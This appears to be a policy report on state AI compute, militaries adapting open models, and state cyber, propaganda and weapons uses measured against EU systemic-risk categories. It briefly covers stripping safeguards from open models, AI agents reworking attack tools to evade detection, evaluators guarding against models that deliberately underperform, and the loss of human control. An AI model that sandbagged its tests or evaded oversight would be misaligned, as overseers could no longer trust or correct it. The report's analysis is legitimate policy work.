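China's state computing power is harder to estimate. Since 2022, its "East Data, West Computing" programme has steered data centres towards eight national hubs, but the state does not own everything there, since private cloud companies build in the hubs alongside state telecoms operators and local governments. In 2022, Chinese owners also stopped submitting machines to TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, presumably to avoid American sanctions. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, has since joined the list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.2 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, ahead of El Capitan. According to TOP500 (2026), no other big Chinese system appeared on the November list.

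LineShine is a weaker AI machine than its rank suggests. It runs on about 45,000 Chinese-designed general-purpose processors and has no AI chips. It reached 7.9 exaflops on a benchmark that mixes high- and low-precision arithmetic, compared with 16.7 for El Capitan. Its builders showed that China can make a leading scientific computer from domestic processors, but this is little evidence of how many AI chips Chinese ministries or the army can use.

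In the Gulf, state-linked firms own the computing power. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and G42, in Abu Dhabi, has close ties to the ruling family. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips to each firm. That is enough for a 90-day training run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any working government laboratory listed below could manage. Both firms have announced far larger sites, including a one-gigawatt campus that G42 is building for OpenAI and others. However, an export licence doesn't show that the chips have been delivered, and an announced campus is even weaker evidence of what runs there.

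The last column below applies the same assumptions throughout: the whole machine, 90 days, 35% of peak speed at 16 bits.

| Machine | Owner or host | AI chips | Status in late 2026 | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | US Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 | Announced | 7 × 10^26 |
| Equinox | US Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 | Announced, past its date | 7 × 10^25 |
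| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore (NNSA) | 44,000 | Running | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos (NNSA) | Not published | Due 2027 and 2028 | Unknown |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, with AMD | 4,000 | Running | 3 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and Jülich | 24,000 | Running | 7 × 10^25 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, for the UK government | 5,448 | Running | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| LineShine | National centre, Shenzhen | None | Running | Perhaps a few times 10^25 |

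### Against the thresholds and the commercial frontier

Every machine in the table with a known speed could pass 10^25 FLOP within 90 days. Solstice would do it in about 32 hours and reach 10^26 in 13 days. El Capitan would take about a week to reach 10^25 and 75 days to reach 10^26. These thresholds mostly do not bind the governments concerned, because of the scope limits already described, so the comparison shows only that a state could train a model large enough to draw scrutiny under civilian law. Solstice would also be well over the 10^20 operations per second at which Executive Order 14110 once required owners to report a cluster, a speed that none of the running machines reaches.

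The largest commercial training runs now far exceed these thresholds. Solstice's total of 7 × 10^26 FLOP is about one and a half times what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. In March 2025, Solstice would have been the fastest known AI machine, a quarter faster than Colossus. Companies rarely publish the compute behind newer models, so the size of the largest runs in late 2026 has to be extrapolated, and the result depends on the trend used. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading machine of June 2026 would reach 5 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which under the same assumptions gives 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, twice Solstice's total. If the compute in the largest training runs has instead kept growing about fourfold a year since Grok-3, the largest would now be above 5 × 10^27 FLOP, some eight times Solstice's total. That would take a bigger cluster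 than projected, a longer run or several sites working together.

Either way, Solstice would be behind on the day it opened. The gap has also tended to widen. Between 2019 and early 2025, the speed of the fastest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the fastest public ones grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, a government whose best machine matched the top commercial cluster today would have one half as fast as the top commercial cluster two years later. Most of this is due to spending. El Capitan and Frontier, Oak Ridge's earlier flagship, cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion.

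### Who holds the world's AI chips?

In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data. The leading machine was Summit, an Energy Department system at Oak Ridge. By 2025 companies owned about 80% and the public sector about 15%. Machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

The 15% public share is probably far too high as a share of all AI compute. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it probably covers government machines much better than company ones, because governments announce theirs. If it included every public machine, the public share would be between 1.5% and 3%. The figure also counts universities, so governments alone would have less. Secret government machines would raise the share, but they would have to be very large to change it much.

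Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of 15 million H100 equivalents, each matching the capacity of one H100 chip. The running state machines with AI chips in the table above add up to roughly 85,000 H100 equivalents, a little over half a percent of that total. Solstice would add about 250,000.

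Epoch AI's breakdown of AI chip ownership has no separate category for governments. The remaining owners it lists are smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese customers and a sizeable group labelled "Other", where most state holdings would fall. Public data do not show what share of the world's AI chips governments hold.

Chip ownership is only a partial guide to who can train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic train theirs on chips that belong mostly to other companies. Epoch AI therefore began to estimate developers' compute use separately in September 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Ministries can also rent computing power. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five largest chip owners. A chip's location and the name on the invoice may therefore both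 suggest a civilian company when an armed force is using the chip.

### What the chips don't supply

The 90-day figures assume that one team gets the whole machine without interruption, which seldom happens at public laboratories because they serve many users. If the Energy Department divided a full year of Solstice equally among the 278 Genesis projects, each would get about 10^25 FLOP, just enough to reach the EU threshold and a small fraction of a frontier run. To train one large model instead, the department would have to make the other users wait, and its industrial partners also have a claim on the machine. At El Capitan, three months of language-model training would displace the nuclear weapons simulations for which the NNSA bought it. In a crisis, a government could order other users to wait, whereas a firm leasing computers to an AI company could not. In ordinary years, the government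 would face objections from the physicists whose work it delayed.

Developing a model also takes computing power beyond the final training run. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, a figure that leaves out the experiments before a run. Developers use spare capacity to try designs at small scale and to serve customers. A laboratory whose only machine can just fit one big run has to guess at choices that a company would test, and a bad guess wastes three months.

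Skilled engineers are probably the scarcest input. Few have kept tens of thousands of chips working on one model for weeks, and most of those who have work for a handful of companies. Universities, where governments usually look for such expertise, produced about 65% of large machine-learning models in 2012 and 10% in 2023. The American laboratories have an advantage over ministries because the contractors that run them are not tied to civil-service salaries. They also have decades of experience with huge machines. Running a fluid simulation on 40,000 chips prepares engineers for some of the problems of training a model on them, such as failing parts and slow links, but not for choosing the training data.

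Training methods are easier to get than they were. Nvidia's Megatron-Core, the software that Argonne plans to use, is public, and developers of open-weight models describe much of what they do. The work after the main training run is less well documented. It needs graded examples, practice tasks with checkable answers and feedback from users, which companies get from their customers. States have data that no company can buy, such as weapons-test records and intercepted communications. This data would help a model with specialised tasks, but much of it must stay on classified networks, which most people who know how to train on it can't access.

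The Swiss model Apertus is the best public test of what a state can do with its own machine. Its developers trained it on up to 4,096 chips of Alps, the system at the Swiss national supercomputing centre. That was under half of the machine, which then ranked among the world's ten fastest. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25. The project showed that a public institution can train a respectable general model from scratch and publish how it did so, but the model fell well short of the commercial models of the same year. Apertus had a modest budget and an unusual commitment to lawful, documented data, so it does not show the most that a determined state could achieve.

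### Borrowed infrastructure

American policy seems to accept that the state will not catch up alone. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 11 companies had pledged AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The dollar figures are the companies' own valuations, and the credits buy time on machines that remain privately owned.

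*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, was written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the national security enterprise "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own". In this account, cloud companies built the compute and frontier laboratories built the models, so Washington is a large customer for technology it can neither replicate nor easily give up.

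That fits the figures for general-purpose models. It fits the weapons laboratories less well, because they control their machines and help to design them, though they still buy the chips from AMD and Nvidia. Most frontier developers also rent computing power, but secrecy makes renting harder for the government. A company can train on any cloud with adequate protection against theft, while an intelligence agency training on intercepted messages needs a site with cleared staff and no connection to other tenants. Lux does not meet those requirements. Its security controls allow export-controlled data, but Oak Ridge has not yet added the stricter controls needed for data about weapons and other defence articles.

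NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in the national-security agencies, ordered a roadmap for high-security AI computing sites. If the government builds them at scale, it will have large computers and classified data in one place for the first time. Until then, an American agency that wants a frontier model for secret work can usually bring a company's finished model onto its own network more quickly than it can train its own.

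## How do armed forces adapt existing models with little computing power?

To use a finished model, an agency has to choose one, train it further on military text, connect it to documents and software, and run it on a network that outsiders can't reach. The table shows roughly how much computing each step takes for a model with 70 billion weights, the size of the larger Apertus model. The chip-hours assume Nvidia H100s running at 35% of peak speed.

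| Job | Compute | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | None | None |
| Fine-tune it on one billion tokens | 4 × 10^20 FLOP | 330 |
| Index one billion tokens of documents for search | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | Under 2 |
| Read or write one billion tokens in daily use | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 110 |

The agency pays the first three costs once, or once per update. It pays the last one every day.

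### Choosing a model and training it further

An armed force can download an open-weight model and keep it permanently. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a technician can carry it on a portable drive to a network with no internet connection. The developer of a closed model licenses it and either installs it on a government network or serves it from a government-approved cloud.

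Fine-tuning costs the same six operations per weight per token as the original training. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a billion tokens the sum is:

6 × 70 billion weights × 1 billion tokens ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP

A billion tokens is roughly 7,500 books of 100,000 words each, more than many armies would have in usable form on one subject. The run would still use only about 1/24,000 of 10^25 FLOP. A single server with eight H100s would finish it in under two days, at a cost of about $1,000 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. This is in line with what the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported after investigating Chinese open-weight models in 2026, that a user could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese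 model for a few thousand dollars of compute.

Memory is often a tighter limit than speed. Adjusting all 70 billion weights means storing several extra numbers for each, which takes more than a terabyte in total. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the job needs about sixteen. Engineers with fewer chips can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. If they also store the original weights at 4 bits each, the whole model fits on one chip.

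In May 2025, a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked for sixteen H100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found the request among thousands of Chinese military procurement documents they read for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The laboratory wanted the chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model and a smaller one from Alibaba. Sixteen H100s would complete the billion-token run in about 21 hours. American rules bar the sale of those chips to the PLA without a licence, but sixteen chips rented abroad would be about a fiftieth of the level at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply.

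Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Retraining all the weights takes as much compute per token as the original training did, so the two can be compared by counting tokens. Apertus was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at five trillion. The billion-token run is one five-thousandth of that.

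When a modifier cannot find out how much compute the original model took, the Commission uses a third of a fixed figure, either 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk or 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Even a third of 10^23 is 80 times the compute of the billion-token run. Some methods need more compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the software rewards the successful attempts, so failed attempts use compute too. If that made the run use a hundred times as much compute, it would exceed a third of 10^23 but would still use only a fiftieth of the compute that would count as a major modification of Apertus.

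The rule is sensible for the thousands of small companies that adapt models to answer customers' emails. It also means that a contractor adapting a model for a European army would usually not become its provider. The original developer keeps its duties, but it tested the model as released and may never learn about the changes.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Good training examples are harder to get than computing time. One cheap source is the output of a stronger model, and training on that output is called distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many by researchers linked to the PLA. In one, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing had ruled out using outside models on classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise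 software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed over 60 of the papers and concluded that the researchers wanted the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to teach than correct answers. With distillation, another developer has already paid for the expensive training run, using chips that export rules did not bar it from buying.

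Researchers also distil image models so that they can run on small machines. PLA scientists described shrinking one so that drones could analyse live video and help choose targets after losing their communications link. Others ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. The papers describe experiments and do not show that any unit in the field uses the results.

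### Connecting the model and running it

A model can use most military documents without being trained on them. Software can split the documents into passages, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the main model to read before it answers. A clerk can add or withdraw a document without retraining the model, and the software can check the analyst's clearance before it retrieves a passage.

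Fine-tuning on classified data offers neither advantage, and it could also expose that data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) cites research in which attackers recovered training data from a model's answers alone. An agency would therefore have to guard a model trained on classified reports as closely as the reports themselves.

Engineers can also let the model write commands, such as a database search or a request for a satellite image, that other programs carry out. This takes little computing power to set up, but every command and result is more text for the model to process.

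Running an adapted model for many users can take far more compute than fine-tuning it. Suppose a million people each use the 70-billion-weight model for 100,000 tokens a day, including the documents it reads for them. Processing those 10^11 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 460 H100s working around the clock. Covering the busy hours might take three times as many. Each day of use would take over thirty times the compute of the fine-tuning run, and two years of use would pass 10^25 FLOP, none of which counts toward training thresholds.

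The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, lists adapting commercial and open-source technology for military missions among the memorandum's aims. It describes the planned high-security computing sites as places to run future AI systems at scale, but does not mention training them there.

### ChatBIT and Defense Llama

ChatBIT shows how little computing power this can take. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, built it by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Some of them worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and others at civilian universities. They trained it on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects, collected online. If each record ran to 500 tokens, one pass through the data would have taken about 4 × 10^18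 FLOP, or three hours on a single H100.

The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a civilian chatbot built on the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures, all of which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. The researchers had aimed to reduce made-up answers, but these measures are poor at catching them, because a sentence with the right vocabulary and one wrong number still scores well.

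Reuters brought the paper to wider attention in November 2024, noting that the researchers had not specified whether ChatBIT was in service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records used a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of tokens behind most models. But the Chinese researchers needed data only for fine-tuning, because Meta had already done the original training. Pineau's doubt about what they had achieved was still fair, since the gains were small. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them once the weights were public.

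Defense Llama is the American counterpart to ChatBIT from the same year. Scale AI said it had fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy, and it offered the model only inside controlled government systems. The Intercept later showed an advertisement for the product to weapons specialists, who called its sample advice on choosing bombs worthless. The advertisement is weak evidence of how the model performs for trained users. Still, outsiders can check even less about Defense Llama from its product launch than about ChatBIT from its paper, which named a test and reported scores.

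### Chinese models in PLA procurement

Since early 2025, Chinese military buyers have turned to domestic models, above all DeepSeek's. Most of the evidence comes from procurement notices. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents from a six-month period in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the notices on the platform, which publishes about 25,000 a day on all subjects. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 pointing to the use of DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen.

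McFaul and Bresnick report that in an August 2025 notice, one unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other units requested DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles and in propaganda software.

By 2026 buyers were naming a wider range of models. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), a news account of the House committees' report, describes a May request for software that would work with four Chinese model families on a military network without internet access. A July notice called for DeepSeek in a cyber range, a training ground for computer attack and defence. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

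*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) treats thousands of earlier PLA tender notices as evidence of priorities and ambitions. A notice shows that someone had a budget and an idea, but not that a supplier delivered, that the system worked or that soldiers used it.

Cheung and Lau found that some pilot projects were under way, and a senior designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of a state-owned aircraft maker, said publicly that their team was using DeepSeek. In *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work, based on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a model. OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war* cites a Reuters report that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle for combat support, but this does not show that the army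 has received it. Use in offices and design bureaus is therefore very probable, but use in combat is unproven.

Cheung and Lau cite specialists at a PLA artillery academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms in the field. The model they considered more suitable reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, including over-aggressive target assignments. Chinese defence research institutes complained that tests had used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

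### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's use of existing models is easier to confirm because it runs its main platform openly. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that staff could use ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok from 31 August 2026. A dispute over usage limits kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.

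GenAI.mil is the clearest example here of models in use, though its uses are the furthest from combat. Its models are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, and officials expected people to use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon described the product as "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean further training or only different hosting, permissions and instructions. The features it listed, such as chat, file handling and custom assistants, closely resemble those of OpenAI's commercial product. If the Pentagon changed only the hosting, permissions and instructions, it adapted the model without any extra training compute.

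Classified work is harder to see. According to the White House fact sheet, eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. This is stronger evidence than a tender because both sides have committed themselves, but it doesn't show how many people use the models there or what they use them for.

### Did policymakers watch the wrong weapons?

Khlaaf and colleagues, from the research organisation AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, argued in October 2024 that compute rules would miss military uses of this kind. In their account, policymakers focused on the risk that AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so chose thresholds on training compute and limits on publishing weights, while armed forces were already using AI to gather intelligence, watch people and select targets.

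The main evidence cited for military adaptation of existing models is the Israeli army's use of three systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, to help direct attacks in Gaza. Commercial models also seemed to be moving toward military use. Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon as an aid to battlefield software, and the contractor Primer advertised a platform that wrote targeting reports from public sources. None of these systems came near the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Executive Order 14110, which almost no model had reached at the time.

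Khlaaf and colleagues would regulate training data instead. Commercial models learn from personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and they fear that this turns civilian data into material for surveillance and target lists. They want developers to keep personal data out of training, and governments to trace where every part of a military AI system comes from. They also want governments to study whether armed forces should have their own models that aren't derived from commercial ones.

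The diagnosis holds up well, since neither the billion-token run nor the much smaller ChatBIT run comes near any training threshold. The evidence of harm fits it less well because, as the three authors acknowledge, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy are not adapted general-purpose models. The authors' remedy, cleaner training data, would not stop an army from connecting a surveillance archive to a model trained on no personal records and using search software to supply the names. It would do more to stop a foreign service from extracting facts about people from a public model.

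Defenders of compute rules can reply that an adapted model inherits the limits of its base model. ChatBIT's base was over a year old and small even when new. Fine-tuning taught it military vocabulary and a style of answering, far short of frontier reasoning. But translating intercepted messages doesn't require frontier reasoning, and open models no longer reliably lag behind the frontier in areas where the lag matters more, such as cyberattacks. The House committees cite a September 2026 report by an American developer, which found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had judged it too dangerous for general release.

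A second reply is that using adapted models widely still takes many chips. The million-user calculation supports this, as do the PLA's requests. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of notices from 2023 to 2026 seeking American-designed AI hardware. One July 2024 notice was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could also provide Nvidia chips. Cheung and Lau also list limited compute as an obstacle to wider adoption. The reply applies to an army-wide assistant or a large group of AI agents, but not to target recognition on a drone, which runs on a small board, as the Ukrainian models do.

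McFaul and Bresnick offer the best defence of chip controls, which is that they affect the PLA's suppliers. The PLA buys models from China's commercial laboratories, and DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so slowing the laboratories should eventually leave the PLA with weaker models to adapt. This argument is persuasive for China, although McFaul and Bresnick note reports that Zhipu is training on Huawei's chips. But chip controls do not restrict American and allied forces, and they cannot withdraw model weights that are already public.

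Gupta and Reddie propose a test that would apply to adapted models regardless of their training compute. They would treat a system as weaponised if its harmful effects are immediate or need only low-resource modification. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not qualify. A regulator could apply this test to an open-weight model by using a few hundred chip-hours to try to adapt it to a harmful task. It could not test a version that an army had fine-tuned on a closed network, so it would have to test the model before the army downloaded it.

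## Which capabilities do states build that civilian rules treat as dangers?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but civilian developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Governments work on the abilities behind all four, for defence, espionage or war.

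A signatory defines levels of risk, tests its model against them and leaves a safety margin for mistakes. If the result is unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or repair the model and then assess it again. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples from each test.

A defence ministry does not have to file such a report on its own systems, so public evidence about state programmes is patchy, and the claims below are graded by their evidence. A claim is *documented* if the state, or a named official or company with direct knowledge, has put it on the record. It is *reported* if it comes from journalists citing unnamed or second-hand sources, and *inferred* if a state has the means and a motive but nobody has produced direct evidence.

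### Cyber operations

Under the code, a model poses a cyber risk if it makes sophisticated attacks much easier or more damaging, for instance by finding software flaws automatically. Anthropic's Mythos did this in spring 2026. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, it found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including one in a 27-year-old operating system and another in a line of code that had passed five million tests. About 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the results. The company's engineers had not set out to give the model this ability.

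Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave about 40 organisations access, mainly so that they could repair their own systems. One was the NSA, which protects American classified networks and also breaks into foreign ones. In May, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported that the agency was looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's software. The news site Semafor reported that the NSA was also using the model for offensive purposes. According to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), Anthropic engineers were helping NSA officials build custom applications, though it was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation.

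The most detailed account is a New York Times report from August, republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), in which current and former officials described tests of whether Mythos could get into highly protected foreign networks. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language summary *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, says the agency was searching for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The tests are reported, but an actual attack with Mythos is only inferred.

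The NSA also used the model to attack its own systems. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed an account from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, that Mythos 5, a newer version, entered almost all of the agency's systems within hours (Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*). A US official quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stressed that this was a red-team test, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weak points. Warner's account is secondhand, and how alarming the result is depends on how much access the testers gave the model at the start, which the NSA has not published.

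In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny, Cyber Command's first AI officer, describes a job that covers both offensive and defensive operations. On a panel, Novotny spoke about training a model "to go hack an entire country" and said that existing military rules already deal with the danger to hospitals and schools, so no special AI policy is needed. A European company training a model for that purpose would have to justify it to the AI Office.

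Russian use is documented in more detail because the company that caught the hackers also supplied their AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents reworked the group's tools whenever security software detected them, and the group stole the software for a drone's vision system. Anthropic had already attributed a largely automated 2025 campaign to a Chinese state group.

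The Russian group used ordinary commercial models, less capable than Mythos, and trained none of its own, so no rule about training compute could have applied to it. However, each search for new security flaws uses computing power, so searching on a large scale takes a lot of it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* suggests that automated discovery could favour countries with a lot of compute. Their advantage would last longer where flaws are fixed slowly. In a 2024 survey of 150 operators of industrial control systems, only 15% installed security updates at least monthly.

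### Influence and surveillance

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. State propaganda offices do this deliberately, and some have used commercial models for it. Anthropic closed four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. One user, an employee of a state outlet, made captions and voice-over scripts from Russian newswires and material published by the foreign intelligence agency and the defence ministry, and at least one piece aired.

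Anthropic also closed three accounts belonging to people who worked within or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. They had used the model to draft campaign plans, operating manuals and articles that appeared to come from independent foreign writers. One of the account holders wrote that the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The effect of these uses is doubtful. One of the Russian posts that Anthropic could match exactly had drawn about 2,000 views.

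The evidence is lopsided because AI companies investigate customers who break their terms and have less reason to publish what governments do under contract. Western states run covert campaigns too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly spread doubts in the Philippines about China's Covid vaccine. The same year, The Intercept published a procurement document in which US special operations forces asked for technology to create convincing fake internet users. Any claim that they obtained it is an inference.

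Surveillance is not one of the code's four named risks, but signatories must also consider broader risks to fundamental rights, which include it. Anthropic's cases include systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, and the Iranian operators kept databases naming foreign officials and opposition figures. The Russian group broke into live camera feeds and took over the messaging accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Beyond these documented cases, we can fairly infer that intelligence agencies with large archives of intercepted messages now use language models to read them, since translation and summary are what such models do best.

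### Nuclear, biological and chemical work

For these weapons, the code mainly addresses barriers to entry. A signatory has to determine whether its model would significantly help someone who could not otherwise build such a weapon. Nuclear-armed states can already build nuclear weapons, and they use AI to improve and maintain the ones they have. The Genesis Mission's aims include weapons design, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three nuclear weapons laboratories. This work is documented, but its results are mostly secret.

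Biological work is harder to grade because the same experiment can serve attack or defence. Britain and the United States openly run laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to develop detectors, protective equipment and vaccines. The US State Department has for years assessed that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological programmes, which both countries deny. No public evidence shows that either programme uses AI, so any claim that they do is a weak inference.

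### Autonomous weapons and loss of control

The code does not list conventional weapons as a risk. Its closest category is loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A drone that attacks whatever matches a target description inside a set area is still doing what its commander asked, so autonomy alone is not loss of control in the code's sense. But armed forces want machines that keep working after an enemy jams their radio link, as the PLA's drone experiments show. By design, nobody can call such a drone back while the link is down, which a civilian developer would treat as a failure.

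*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) surveys military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities between 2019 and 2024. The table gives examples from the five states with the most discussed programmes. The grades concern AI's role in choosing targets, which is often less certain than the weapon's existence.

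| State | System | Status by 2024 | AI role in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Project Maven, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets | Deployed | Documented |
| China | Jetank, an aircraft that carries swarms of drones | Demonstrated | Inferred |
| Russia | Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target | Deployed | Reported |
| Ukraine | Saker Scout, a small four-rotor drone | Deployed | Reported |
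| Israel | Lavender, which lists people as suspected militants | Deployed | Reported, and disputed by the army |

Israel's Harpy, a precursor to some of these weapons, dates from the late 1980s and homes in on radar stations. It behaves predictably because it follows one simple signal, whereas a neural network trained to recognise vehicles can fail in ways its makers did not foresee. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

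On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

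Hegseth needs authorisation from Congress to create a command of this type, and the command does not yet exist. If no legislation arrives, the memo's fallback is for him to delegate whatever powers he already has. The command's mission statement is mostly about producing cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. A person may steer an unmanned system the whole time, so the command's name is weak evidence that its weapons will choose their own targets. The Pentagon has a separate policy for weapons that do, Directive 3000.09.

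### Testing for a danger means producing it

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get it to do that thing as well as it can. Under the code, they should try as hard as a realistic attacker would, with similar tools, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Independent evaluators should normally get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A thorough test therefore leaves the laboratory with a working example of the dangerous ability.

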